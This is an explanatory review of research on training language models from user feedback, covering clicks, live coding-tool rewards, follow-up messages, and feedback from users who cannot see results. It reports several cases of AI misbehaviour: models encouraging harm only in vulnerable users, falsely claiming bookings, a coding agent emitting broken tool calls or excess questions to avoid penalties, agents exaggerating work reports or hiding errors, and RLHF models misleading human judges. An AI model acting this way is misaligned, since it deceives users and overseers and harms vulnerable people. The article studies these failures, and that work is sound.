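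In therapy-talk, Williams and colleagues then reduced the share of users who rewarded harmful encouragement. Even at 2%, the model learned to encourage those users while giving everyone else sensible advice, because targeting earns more reward than treating everyone the same. If harmful encouragement earned +1 from the 2% and −1 from everyone else, a model that encouraged everybody would average −0.96, so training would suppress the behaviour. A model that can tell the two groups apart can earn +1 from both by giving each what it rewards. The model used background details about each user to tell them apart, and the result held even when those details didn't describe the vulnerable users as gullible. The researchers tested this kind of targeting only in therapy-talk.

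Adding ordinary safety examples did little to prevent the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data, although it improved the models' scores on safety benchmarks. The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to filter out conversations in which the model had behaved harmfully. This often reduced the harm, but it backfired in booking-assistance, where the model stopped lying about bookings and instead nudged users away from making them, which the filter was worse at detecting. In therapy-talk and political-questions, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through.

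Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training on the simulated feedback. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model's scores were no different from the original's. If the harmful behaviour appears only with particular users, the tests would not detect it because they don't include those users.

No real person gave any of this feedback, and Williams and colleagues concede that their users aren't representative and that the action-advice setting is unrealistic. But they argue that the result needs only a small minority of real users to behave this way, and that repeating the experiment on people would be costly and possibly unethical. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which models trained on the judgements of real annotators misled those annotators. They argue that annotators should be harder to exploit than users, because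 a model usually has no information about who will judge its answers.

The reply is convincing about the incentive but less so about the speed. The simulated users rated every response, whereas real users rarely click. At Meta's heart rate of 0.1%, a million responses would produce roughly a thousand hearts, of which about 20 would come from a vulnerable 2% of users. A reward model might well miss a pattern in those 20. The danger is greater if vulnerable users click more often than others, or if the product collects a behavioural signal from every response.

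### Training on live use

Meta became more cautious about training on clicks. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of the model behind the company's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their main reward came from trained annotators' comparisons, because user signals remained noisy despite extensive filtering. They tried predicting hearts, thumbs up, thumbs down, written feedback, and whether the user sent another message within ten minutes. They kept only the predictions of thumbs up and of another message, and used them to select examples for the model to imitate. They say it is still an open question how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning.

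Treating another message from the user as a sign of satisfaction favours answers that keep a chat going, while the heart reward favoured answers that ended it. A user who writes back to complain also counts as continuing. The two signals come from the same company's products but favour opposite behaviour on something as simple as saying goodbye, so neither can be a direct measure of answer quality.

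Nie and colleagues aimed to increase engagement, meaning how often people used the characters and how much. Seven of the eight versions released to the public did so in week-long live tests. The exception, the twelfth version, is a clear example of over-optimisation. On prompts from users, the reward model scored its answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%, yet the amount of use per active user fell by 2.9%. On prompts from internal testing, its win rate was only 43.7%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

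Coding tools get more frequent feedback. Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key or rejects by ignoring it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) reports that the model handles over 400 million requests a day. Every suggestion shown provides feedback, so Cursor doesn't depend on the few users who choose to click on a rating.

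The reward has to discourage bad suggestions without discouraging all of them. In a simplified version that Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so it pays to show only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance. Training makes suggestions that earned a positive reward more likely and those that earned a negative one less likely. The calculation behind each update is correct only for suggestions that the current model produced, so after an update the old data no longer fit. Cursor therefore releases the updated model to users and collects new data, a cycle that took 1.5 to 2 hours in September 2025.

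The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The total number of accepted suggestions was therefore about the same as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The benefit was fewer interruptions, which is worth having, but reporting only the acceptance rate could give the impression that the tool had become much more useful.

Programmers may also accept a suggestion and then delete it. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a new model for the company's own coding assistant had a 12% higher acceptance rate and produced 20% more characters that programmers accepted and kept. The second measure is harder to inflate with trivial suggestions or with code that looks right but is soon deleted.

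By March 2026 Cursor was applying the same approach to Composer, its coding agent. Jackson and colleagues say the company can release an improved version as often as every five hours, after running automated tests for serious regressions. In a live comparison, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The company reported these small gains itself, without margins of error. They could still add up if each cycle produced similar ones, but a fault in the reward can grow just as quickly.

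Jackson and colleagues describe two such faults. Composer reads files and runs commands through tool calls, and Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call. A broken call therefore brought no penalty, while a real attempt at a hard task risked one, and the model began to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. The model also began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Some questions are useful, but the reward never discouraged asking too many, and the share of responses with edits fell until Cursor changed the reward. A reward of zero for doing nothing keeps bad suggestions off the screen in Tab, but in Composer it gave the model a way to avoid the work.

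Cursor argues that live training makes such tricks easier to catch than simulated training does, because real users with work to do won't put up with them. That is plausible for broken tool calls, which stop people from getting their code. It is much less reassuring for flattery, which may please users. Cursor caught the excess of questions because it was already tracking how often the agent edited code.

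Frequent updates also depend on quick reactions. Most Composer users respond within an hour of an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work alone for longer, with users returning only every few hours or less often. They think this feedback will be rarer but clearer, because the user will be judging finished work.

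## Learning from what users write next

A user who asks a chatbot for a chart and gets one without labels might reply "no" or "label the y-axis". Both replies are negative, but only the second shows how to improve the chart. Some training methods use only whether a reply is positive or negative, while others also use its content. Researchers disagree about whether using the content makes models better.

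Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much the content of user feedback helps a model revise a single answer. They had a language model plant errors in OpenAI o3's answers to 500 hard questions, mostly about programming, maths and logic. In one example, a database command that should delete only inactive accounts deletes every account. Two models then tried to improve the faulty answers, with or without a comment from a simulated user. A comment that said only "wrong" raised the share of errors fixed by about 3 percentage points for the larger model (Google's Gemini 3 Flash) and 10 points for the smaller one (Alibaba's Qwen3-8B). Pointing out the problem raised it by 6 points for the larger model and 17 for the smaller, and explaining the fix raised it by 9 and 32.

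These gains last for one conversation. Training them into the weights is harder, because the model has to give the better answer to people who haven't complained yet. Hancock and colleagues tried this in 2019 with a "self-feeding" chatbot, which estimated from each message whether the user was satisfied. If so, the chatbot learned to imitate the user's message; otherwise, it asked what it should have said and learned from the reply. JUICER, a 2022 method from Shi and colleagues, trained one model to recognise unsatisfactory replies that nobody had rated and another to correct bad replies with the help of users' written comments. The chatbot then learned from the corrected replies. Both systems asked users for feedback, whereas newer methods use what people write without being asked.

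### Training on polarity

The simplest method records only whether feedback is positive or negative. A language model reads each conversation, finds the messages that contain feedback and marks the answer before each one as good or bad. In their 2024 study, Don-Yehiya and colleagues first trained three models, of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters, to imitate only answers that users had praised, about 8,400 in total. An annotator who didn't know which model had written which answer compared 100 pairs of answers for each model and preferred the trained version in 69% to 82% of them.

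The win rates compare the trained models with their own pretrained versions, which had only learned to continue text. Training those versions to imitate almost any decent chat answers would probably have improved them, so the win rates alone don't show how much the praise contributed.

Liu and colleagues used both praise and complaints to train Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, which other researchers had already trained on chats. Their training method, KTO, makes praised answers more likely and criticised ones less likely. GPT-4 scored the models' answers to two sets of questions. MT-Bench has 80 short two-part questions written by people. WildBench has 1,024 requests from real users, of which they used 500. Its requests are harder and average about 500 tokens, compared with about 90 for MT-Bench.

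### Rewriting the answer

A complaint shows that an answer was bad but doesn't supply a good one, so Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the original request, the answer and the complaint, and had it write a better answer. They then trained Vicuna and Mistral to give this new answer to the original request, without seeing the complaint.

GPT-4o-mini is stronger than most of the models in the logs, so its rewrites would be better than the old answers even if the complaints were useless. To allow for this, the researchers also had it answer the same requests from scratch, seeing neither the old answer nor the complaint. A further version used new answers to randomly chosen requests. Apart from KTO, each version used 20,000 conversations:

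| Source | Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| LMSYS | KTO | 6.09 | 3.88 | 21.3 | −18.8 |
| LMSYS | New answers, random requests | 6.37 | 6.02 | 28.9 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS | New answers, requests that drew complaints | 6.53 | 5.87 | 28.7 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS | Rewrites using the complaints | 6.68 | 5.86 | 24.5 | 41.5 |
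| WildChat | KTO | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| WildChat | New answers, random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| WildChat | New answers, requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| WildChat | Rewrites using the complaints | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

KTO hardly changed Vicuna's MT-Bench score and lowered its WildBench score. It helped Mistral, but much less than training it to imitate GPT-4o-mini did. Choosing requests that had drawn complaints was not clearly better than choosing requests at random. It raised Vicuna's MT-Bench scores but lowered Mistral's, and it didn't raise either model's WildBench scores.

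Comparing training on the rewrites with training on new answers to the same requests tests whether the content helps. The rewrites raised MT-Bench scores in three of four cases, by 0.15 to 0.55 points, and made no difference in the fourth. They lowered WildBench scores in all four, by 4 to 20 points, and Vicuna scored lower than it had before any training. Liu and colleagues trained each version five times and found that these differences were larger than the variation between runs. But a gain of 0.15 on MT-Bench's 80 questions could still depend on the choice of questions.

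Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, and that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes. For example, a user asks for a summary and then says it should be half a page. Training pairs the half-page rewrite with the original request, which didn't mention length. After many such pairs, the model may start imposing conditions that users didn't ask for.

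Two other explanations are consistent with the complaints being informative. GPT-4o-mini saw the old answer only when it was also given the complaint, so it may have patched a mediocre draft instead of writing a better answer from scratch. The detector that found the complaints was also inaccurate, so some rewrites probably adapted the old answer to an unrelated follow-up question.

Liu and colleagues also compared the answers directly, using a reward model to score them. Given only the original request, the reward model scored the rewrite above the from-scratch answer in 19% of LMSYS cases and 9% of WildChat cases. Adding the complaint to the input raised these figures to 48% and 44%. Information about what the user wanted therefore removed most of the rewrites' disadvantage, but they still scored higher in fewer than half of cases.

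### Learning from hindsight

Self-distillation, the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues that compares a model's predictions with and without the follow-up, needs neither a stronger model nor a rewritten answer. Let x be the conversation up to the user's request, y the answer and o the user's next message. Each token y_i of the answer gets the score

A_i = log [π(y_i | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(y_i | x, earlier tokens)]

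where π is the probability the model gives to the token. In the researchers' example, a user wants a yes or no on whether water is wet, and the model answers yes but adds a sentence. The user complains that they had asked for only yes or no. If the complaint lowers the probability of an extra word from 0.4 to 0.1, that word scores log(0.25) = −1.39, and training makes it less likely. A word whose probability doubles scores +0.69, and training makes it more likely.

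The full objective covers every token the model could have chosen at each position, as well as the one in the answer:

loss = Σ_i KL(model without the follow-up ‖ model with the follow-up)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. During each update, the model that sees the follow-up is a fixed teacher, and the model that doesn't see it moves towards the teacher's predictions. On average, scoring only the tokens in the answer gives the same update as the full objective, provided the model wrote the answer itself.

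Kleine Buening and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument that the method increases the user's unobserved reward, r. They assume that users tend to write the messages they find most rewarding. They also assume that a model shown the follow-up reweights possible answers by how likely each was to prompt it. The average score of a whole answer is then

r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

Z depends on the answer as well as the prompt, unlike the leftover term in DPO, so a higher score needn't mean a higher reward. Reweighting answers as the researchers assume would also make a wrong answer more probable after a complaint, because users are more likely to write "that's wrong" after a wrong answer than after a right one. The method can avoid this because the researchers' prompt tells the model to use the follow-up as guidance for its answer. The researchers call their assumptions idealised, and the case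 for the method rests on its results.

They trained on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a selection from WildChat that favours conversations with signs of dissatisfaction or requests for revision. These yielded about 50,000 answers with a follow-up. They then repeated the training on 14,000 WildChat conversations chosen at random. The results for Qwen3-8B were:

| Benchmark | Before | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
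|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (instructions a program can check) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard, coding and maths | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small. The 1.1-point gain on IFEval is about 6 of 541 prompts. Randomly chosen conversations gave smaller gains and slightly worse coding and maths, so the choice of conversations matters. Of the other three models, Qwen3-4B gained 8 points on AlpacaEval but lost about one point on coding and maths. The other two, both versions of the open model Olmo 3, improved only slightly.

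Copying the answers in the logs, which came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, can't alone explain the model's improvement. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate those answers, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. Training with follow-ups shuffled between conversations would test more directly whether the users' words mattered. The eBay study ran this kind of test with star ratings and found that they had added nothing.

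The method adapts much faster to a single user. In a test with a simulated user who liked short, casual and simple summaries, Qwen3-4B's answers beat those of the original model more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges, and more than 95% after 200. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 exchanges, the model adapted to the new ones. But the simulated user commented only on these preferences, and the same language model that played the user also judged the results. The researchers instructed it to consider style and ignore factual accuracy, so the test couldn't detect whether the summaries had become less accurate.

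Self-distillation also learns from whatever a user encourages. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that it can't distinguish a helpful correction from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. This matters in practice because some of the praise in LMSYS came from people who were jailbreaking the model. The researchers suggest adding principles to the prompt that contains the follow-up, but they did not test this.

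### Different updates for different feedback

One message can contain several requests that deserve different treatment. A user might reply to a summary with "the budget is 3 million, not 2, put the figures in a table, and write me a birthday poem too". Every good summary of that report should include the corrected figure, the table suits some readers, and the poem has nothing to do with the summary. The self-distillation method described above learns from all three together.

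Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, split each message into separate points and sort them by their relation to the original request. Let V be the set of answers that fully satisfy the request:

- *Fix*: every answer in V has the property the user asks for, so an answer without it is faulty. The correct budget figure is an example.
- *Spec*: only some answers in V have it, so it is a compatible refinement. The table is an example.
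- *Null*: the point is vague, irrelevant, in conflict with the request or a new request, like the poem.

The model being trained does the sorting before training starts. Li and colleagues train two small sets of additional weights, called adapters, and leave the original weights unchanged. One adapter, the *Generalist*, learns only from Fix points, through self-distillation. An extra term in its loss keeps it close to the original model, so that correcting a figure doesn't also change the tone. The other, the *Specialist*, reads the request and the Generalist's answer and decides whether to keep the answer or suggest a refinement. If it suggests one, the Generalist revises the answer once. Null points have no effect on either adapter.

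Qwen3-8B classified 19% of the points in real users' feedback as Fix, 43% as Spec and 38% as Null, and a second model gave nearly the same split. If these classifications are roughly right, only about a fifth of what users ask for should change a model's default behaviour.

Li and colleagues tested the method on MemoryBench, where a language model simulates the users, and on real conversations. On MemoryBench, it raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, while self-distillation on whole messages raised it to 49.6. For Ministral 3, a 14-billion-parameter model from Mistral, the selective method raised the score from 49.8 to 53.2, while self-distillation lowered it to 48.7. After training on 15,000 real examples, Ministral gained 3.8 points on IFEval and 2.5 on AlpacaEval, and its MMLU-Pro score barely changed.

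Most of the gain from real feedback came from the Specialist, which accounted for 2.4 of the 3.8 points on IFEval and 2.1 of the 2.5 on AlpacaEval. Some of this gain may come from giving the model a second pass at its answer. The Specialist also had to learn when to leave an answer unchanged. When the researchers removed the examples that called for no change, Ministral's IFEval score fell from 69.7 to 57.6.

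The experiments provide less evidence that refinements harm a model's default behaviour. When Li and colleagues trained the Generalist on Fix and Spec points together, without a Specialist, Ministral scored 67.6 on IFEval, compared with 67.3 when they discarded the Spec points. The results on AlpacaEval and MemoryBench were similarly close. Sorting the feedback helped mainly by providing data to train the Specialist.

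Simulated users are also much easier to learn from than real ones. A language model judged whether the first piece of feedback in each task was relevant, specific, actionable and clear about the problem. The feedback met all four conditions in 97% of MemoryBench tasks, which use simulated users, but in only 50% of tasks with real users. Results with simulated feedback, including the rapid adaptation to one user described above, may therefore overstate what developers could achieve with real conversations.

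### Noisy feedback or poor judges

Liu and colleagues concluded that user feedback is a noisy signal to learn from. In their 2026 study, Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that the signal is strong and that the automatic judges fail to recognise it. Besides the planted errors, they used 1,000 complaints from real conversations. Models revised each answer with and without the user's feedback, and a stronger language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored whether each revision had resolved the issue. In a separate comparison, the same model judged which of the two revisions was better:

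| | Planted errors, large model | Planted errors, small model | Real feedback, large model | Real feedback, small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue resolved without feedback | 86% | 49% | 70% | 26% |
| Issue resolved with feedback | 96% | 81% | 89% | 53% |
| Judge preferred the feedback version | 27% | 51% | 33% | 35% |
| Judge preferred the other version | 38% | 34% | 55% | 52% |
| Judge preferred the feedback version when only it had resolved the issue | 55% | 81% | 34% | 54% |

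The bottom row excludes cases where both versions resolve the issue, because there may be good reasons to prefer the one written without feedback. With real feedback and the large model, the judge still picked the version that resolved the issue only 34% of the time, over 215 cases.

The planted errors give the best support for the reply. In a manual check of 64 answers with planted errors, 92% were clearly wrong, so a judge that prefers an uncorrected answer has usually made a mistake. When the error was the only difference, the judge preferred the original answer to the faulty one at least 96% of the time, but it was less accurate when comparing two full revisions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that style changes made up a larger share of the improvements when the model had no feedback than when it had some, and they think the polish misled the judge.

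They also found that a model is worse at judging errors it can't fix alone. Gemini 3 Flash compared pairs of revisions by the small model in which only the revision made with feedback was right. It chose correctly in 88% of cases where it had fixed the error without help, and in 72% where it had needed feedback. This is a problem for anyone who uses a model to judge feedback it couldn't have produced.

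A human comparison from 2024 also gives some reason to distrust the reward model that Liu and colleagues used as a judge in their direct comparisons. Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on praised answers. Their annotator preferred its answers to the pretrained model's 69% of the time, but the same reward model preferred them only 48% of the time. The human figure comes from one person and a very small model.

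The evidence from real conversations is much weaker. There, a revision counts as a success if it addresses the user's feedback, which favours the version written with that feedback in view. If a user insists on a wrong date and the model gives in, the revision can still count as a success. Don-Yehiya and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is only approximate for real data.

People also often disagreed with these scores. An annotator agreed closely with the automatic scores on planted errors (κ = 0.81), but much less on 63 real examples (κ = 0.24). If the scorer and the annotator each passed about 60% of the real examples, a κ of 0.24 means they agreed on about 64% of them, compared with 52% by chance.

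Scoring errors matter most in the bottom row of the table. Suppose both versions really resolved the issue in 700 of the 1,000 real cases, and the scorer wrongly failed 10% of successful answers. It would place about 0.9 × 0.1 × 700 = 63 cases in the group where only the feedback version seemed to succeed. In those 63, which would be 29% of the group's 215 cases, the judge could prefer either version without making a mistake. A perfect judge would still have scored at least 71%, so errors at this rate can't explain a figure as low as 34%. But the scorer may well have made more errors, so the judge's true accuracy is unclear.

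The judge was also never given the feedback. That is fair for planted errors, because the request is enough to establish which answer is right, but the request may not reveal what a user with a real complaint wanted. When Liu and colleagues gave their judge the complaint, it chose the feedback version much more often, though still only about half the time. The same lack of information could partly explain Don-Yehiya and colleagues' results on real data. The judge may also have detected faults that the resolution score missed, since the annotators said they couldn't rule out new errors in the revisions.

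Don-Yehiya and colleagues had also filtered the 1,000 real complaints, using a language model to remove feedback that reflected one person's taste or situation, such as a user's later remark that a pasta recipe should be vegan. The model classified only 47.9% of the feedback as relevant to everyone who might ask the same question. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its decisions. In their reply, Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore defend the more useful half of the feedback, while Liu and colleagues trained on complaints without such a filter. The need to remove more than half of the data supports Liu and colleagues' view that unfiltered feedback is noisy.

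Don-Yehiya and colleagues made the fairer comparison in one respect, because both of their versions were revisions of the same draft and only the feedback differed. But they didn't train any models. They expect their findings to hold for training, but a correction that improves one answer may still teach a model the wrong general habit, as the half-page summary could.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed that feedback helps models fix real errors and that automatic judges often miss the improvement. Liu and colleagues showed that one way of training on unfiltered complaints worked worse, as judged by GPT-4, than imitating a stronger model's fresh answers to long requests. A biased judge could explain part of that result, as could the weak drafts, the inaccurate detector and complaints that applied to only one user. Kleine Buening and colleagues and Li and colleagues report gains on IFEval, where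 a program checks the answers instead of a language model. These gains suggest that real feedback can improve a model's general behaviour, though only modestly so far.

A better test would train two copies of a model on revisions of the same drafts, one on revisions written with the users' feedback and the other on revisions written without it. Programming tasks would work well because researchers could run the code each copy wrote for new requests and wouldn't need a judge.

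## Feedback from users who cannot see the result

Suppose two AI agents receive the same request to book a flight. One books it, and the other only says that it has. Both send the user the same messages. A user who sees only these messages will react to both agents in the same way, perhaps with a sincere "thanks, that's perfect". Training on that reply reinforces the false report as strongly as the real booking.

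*Informed feedback* comes from someone who could see whether the agent did the task properly. The thanks in this example are honest but uninformed, and reading them more carefully doesn't help:

odds of success after a reaction = odds before it × P(reaction | success) / P(reaction | failure)

If users react to real and false bookings alike, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. If 70% of the claimed bookings are real, then 70% of those that users give thanks for are also real. In general, a reaction carries no more information about the outcome than the user had. If the user later gets a confirmation email from the airline, their next reaction may be informed by it.

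The simulated booking agent that learned to claim success after a failed booking exploited this gap in what users knew.

Politeness causes a different problem. A user may know that the agent failed and still write "thank you for trying, I'll look on my own". The wording hints at the failure, so a better method of interpreting user reactions could detect it.

### Satisfied raters and failed tasks

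*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) measured how well satisfaction tracks success on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks. The agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or orders in a database, and the benchmark checks the result. Three people rated 150 of these conversations. The agent had failed in 57.5% of the conversations they rated as satisfying and in 57.3% of the whole sample. The raters agreed well with each other, but their ratings carried practically no information about whether the agent had succeeded.

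A language model that saw the customer's goal and the agent's actions did better. In a larger set where 40% of conversations had failed, only 20% of the conversations it accepted were failures. The figure was 33% for a model that saw neither and judged how the conversation felt. The two models also had different instructions, so the extra evidence may not explain the whole difference.

Agents often make the problem worse by overstating what they have done. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 69% of the unfaithful claims exaggerated what the work had achieved. One agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see all the findings. The page still requested only 100, so the change had no effect there. A user who thanked the agent before refreshing would have given positive feedback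 on a fix that didn't work.

### A model that trained on its users' reactions every night

In *Learning through Discernment* (November 2026), Kongsilp studied what happens when a small model trains on such reactions for weeks, using 127 simulated runs of up to a year. On each simulated day, the model attempted 30 tasks, and a judge decided which attempts were good enough to learn from. Each night, training adjusted a small set of added weights to make the model imitate the accepted attempts from that day and recent days.

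Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model has to find and buy a product that matches a request. The model had 600 million parameters and initially scored about 13 out of 100 on test tasks. Kongsilp first compared four judges and a model that didn't train at all, with five runs of each:

| Judge | What it used | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark | The true outcome | 63 |
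| A fixed rule | The simulated user's verdict, read without error | 42 |
| The model itself | Its own actions and purchase | 27 |
| The model itself | The same, plus the user's words | 23 |
| None | No training | 14 |

The models that judged their own output learned quickly, then declined. In year-long runs, models that also received user feedback peaked at about 52 in the first week and ended at 5, while the one trained on true outcomes ended at 61. Three other ways of adding or updating the trainable weights didn't prevent the decline.

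These scores mostly measure whether the model completed a purchase. Before training, it bought something on 19% of test tasks, and after two weeks of training on true outcomes, it did so on 99%. The products it bought matched the requests no better than before. In the runs that collapsed, the model had almost stopped buying.

### Telling thanks from approval

Kongsilp then used a separate model, kept fixed during each run, to judge from the user's reaction. The model received the request, the user's words and what the user did next, but not what the agent had done. Kongsilp built three versions.

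The first version learned from satisfaction labels in an existing dataset. With a simulated user who reacted plainly to each outcome, four of its five runs scored between 34 and 59 on day 14, and the other scored 6.

The second learned from labels written by a larger language model and faced a more realistic user, who sometimes gave up politely or moved on without comment. Two runs reached 55 and 57, but three fell to between 0 and 3 after one night. In one case that contributed to these collapses, the user had asked for loafers and the agent had bought nothing. The user wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" before leaving, and the reader gave this the top score with 92% confidence.

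Such a mistake could do so much damage because the model learned from at most six attempts on the first night. In these runs, each step also counted as a separate lesson, so a failed attempt that used all 15 steps counted as much as five three-step purchases. Giving every attempt equal weight and waiting for five lessons before training reduced the collapses from three in five to two in five. Once a model had stopped buying, it produced few successes to learn from.

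The third version first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and gave a score only if it was. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of polite give-ups and complaints for success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. It also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% compared with 70%. Kongsilp wrote the third version's labelling guide after seeing the second version fail, and the guide included an example almost identical to the loafers message, so this test favoured the third version.

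Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 achieved with true outcomes. The fifth fell to zero after learning, on the first night, from a single example of politely giving up.

By day 60 the four successful runs had declined to between 9 and 22, although only 2–10% of their lessons were failures. Kongsilp does not settle on a cause. The most obvious explanation is that these models gained too few lessons, about two a day compared with 20 when judgments came from the benchmark. Kongsilp doubts this because models with even fewer lessons had kept their gains in an earlier experiment. But that experiment lasted only 14 days, and the later runs also kept their gains for that long.

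Repetition may also have contributed to the decline. Each night's training included roughly the last 40 to 50 lessons. With two new lessons a day instead of 20, the model would train on each one for more than 20 nights instead of about two, and could overfit to a few purchases. Kongsilp proposes training on true outcomes, but with only two lessons a day, which would show whether scarcity alone causes the decline.

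Among the 97 WebShop runs that learned something within 14 days, those with a higher share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation ρ = −0.81). Kongsilp acknowledges that this is partly circular, because a collapsed model can produce only failures. Without the runs judged by the benchmark, the correlation was −0.61.

The first night gives better evidence, because all the models started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs that used one of the three readers, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven collapsed. None of the other 13 collapsed, although one of them never learned anything.

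### Customers who couldn't check

In WebShop, the simulated user always knew what the agent had bought. Kongsilp also tested the third reader on τ²-bench, where the customer sees the conversation but not the database. The reader generally understood the customers correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures. In one failed attempt, a customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent didn't complete the task, but the customer said in French that this was perfect and all they needed.

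The 80% figure is high partly because the models were weak. In one run the agent completed only 17% of its practice tasks in the first five days, so accepting conversations at random would have produced a similar share of failures. A stronger agent would add fewer failed conversations to the training data, even if the customers who thanked it knew no more about the result.

The customer can still learn something from the conversation itself. Before any training, the reader detected approval after 50% of successful shop tasks and 6% of failed ones, so by the formula above, approval multiplied the odds of success by about eight. For airline tasks, it detected approval after 6% of successes and 30% of failures, so approval divided the odds by five. This may be because some airline tasks require the agent to refuse a request, and a customer is less likely to thank an agent for a correct refusal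 than for a promise it shouldn't have made.

The models with 1.7 billion parameters completed 23% of test tasks before training and 4% after 30 days of learning from reactions. Models of the same size trained on true outcomes also got worse, falling to 13%. About three quarters of the correct lessons for this second group came from airline tasks. The group improved on airline tasks but got worse on shop tasks and on telephone support, which it never practised. With only three runs of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% could be chance. Among the smaller models, those trained on reactions ended slightly ahead of those trained on true outcomes (15% versus 13%). The benchmark therefore offers only limited evidence that thanks from users who could not see the result caused the decline.

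Kongsilp, the study's only author, simulated all the users and tested only models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Kongsilp also designed the WebShop user to be polite. When the agent bought nothing, the user gave up half the time, and it is unknown how often real users do this or how politely. The training recipe differed too, since the model could retry rejected attempts and learn from the retries with every WebShop judge except the benchmark. The study shows that a few false lessons can ruin a small model trained this way, but it doesn't establish how often this would happen in a real product.

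### What evaluators infer from a clean log

Earlier theoretical work explains why training can reward an agent for hiding failures. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, replaced the rewards in the Bradley–Terry model with the rewards an evaluator expects, given what they saw:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(E[r | what they saw of A] − E[r | what they saw of B])

Their example is an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose half of all attempts fail, and a successful installation is worth 6, a failure with a visible error −4, and a failure with a hidden error −5. The agent then averages 1 per attempt if it shows errors and 0.5 if it hides them.

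An evaluator who sees no error message can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried the task, and not trying is worth 0. If they think there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, they value the clean log at −0.5. Hiding errors then appears to be worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 2.75, and training favours it. Showing errors would look at least as good only if the evaluator put the chance of a hidden failure at 80% or more.

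Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, because the agent gets a better evaluation by making people overestimate its work. More suspicion from evaluators can cause the opposite problem, *overjustification*, in which an agent does something worse in order to look better. For example, it may fill the log with unwanted details to show that it did the work. Lang and colleagues consider the case where what the evaluator sees depends only on what happened. They prove that if the agent that evaluators rate highest is not actually the best, it shows at least one of these problems when compared with a truly best agent that evaluators rate lower.

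Collecting more comparisons helps with random label errors, but not when evaluators can't see the result. A developer who knew exactly what evaluators believed could correct for some of the gap. In small simulations, this correction led to the best behaviour in three of four cases, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three to luck. Even with this knowledge, the feedback may not be enough to determine the true reward. For example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so developers can't learn from the feedback how much worse the evaluator would consider an installation where it was.

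*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the same idea. If someone praises a robot because they wrongly think it has grasped a ball, the developer should treat the praise as approval of grasping the ball, not of what the robot did. This work is also theoretical, and finding out what real evaluators believe remains difficult.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

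Evaluators can also lack the time to use the information they have. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a program. The researchers compared people's judgements of answers from 7-billion-parameter models before and after RLHF. For the story questions, they used two reward models, one based on judgements of similar answers and one on general chat preferences. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed two simple tests.

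| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar answers | +6 points | 41% | 65% |
| Stories, general preferences | +9 points | 47% | 70% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14 points | 30% | 48% |

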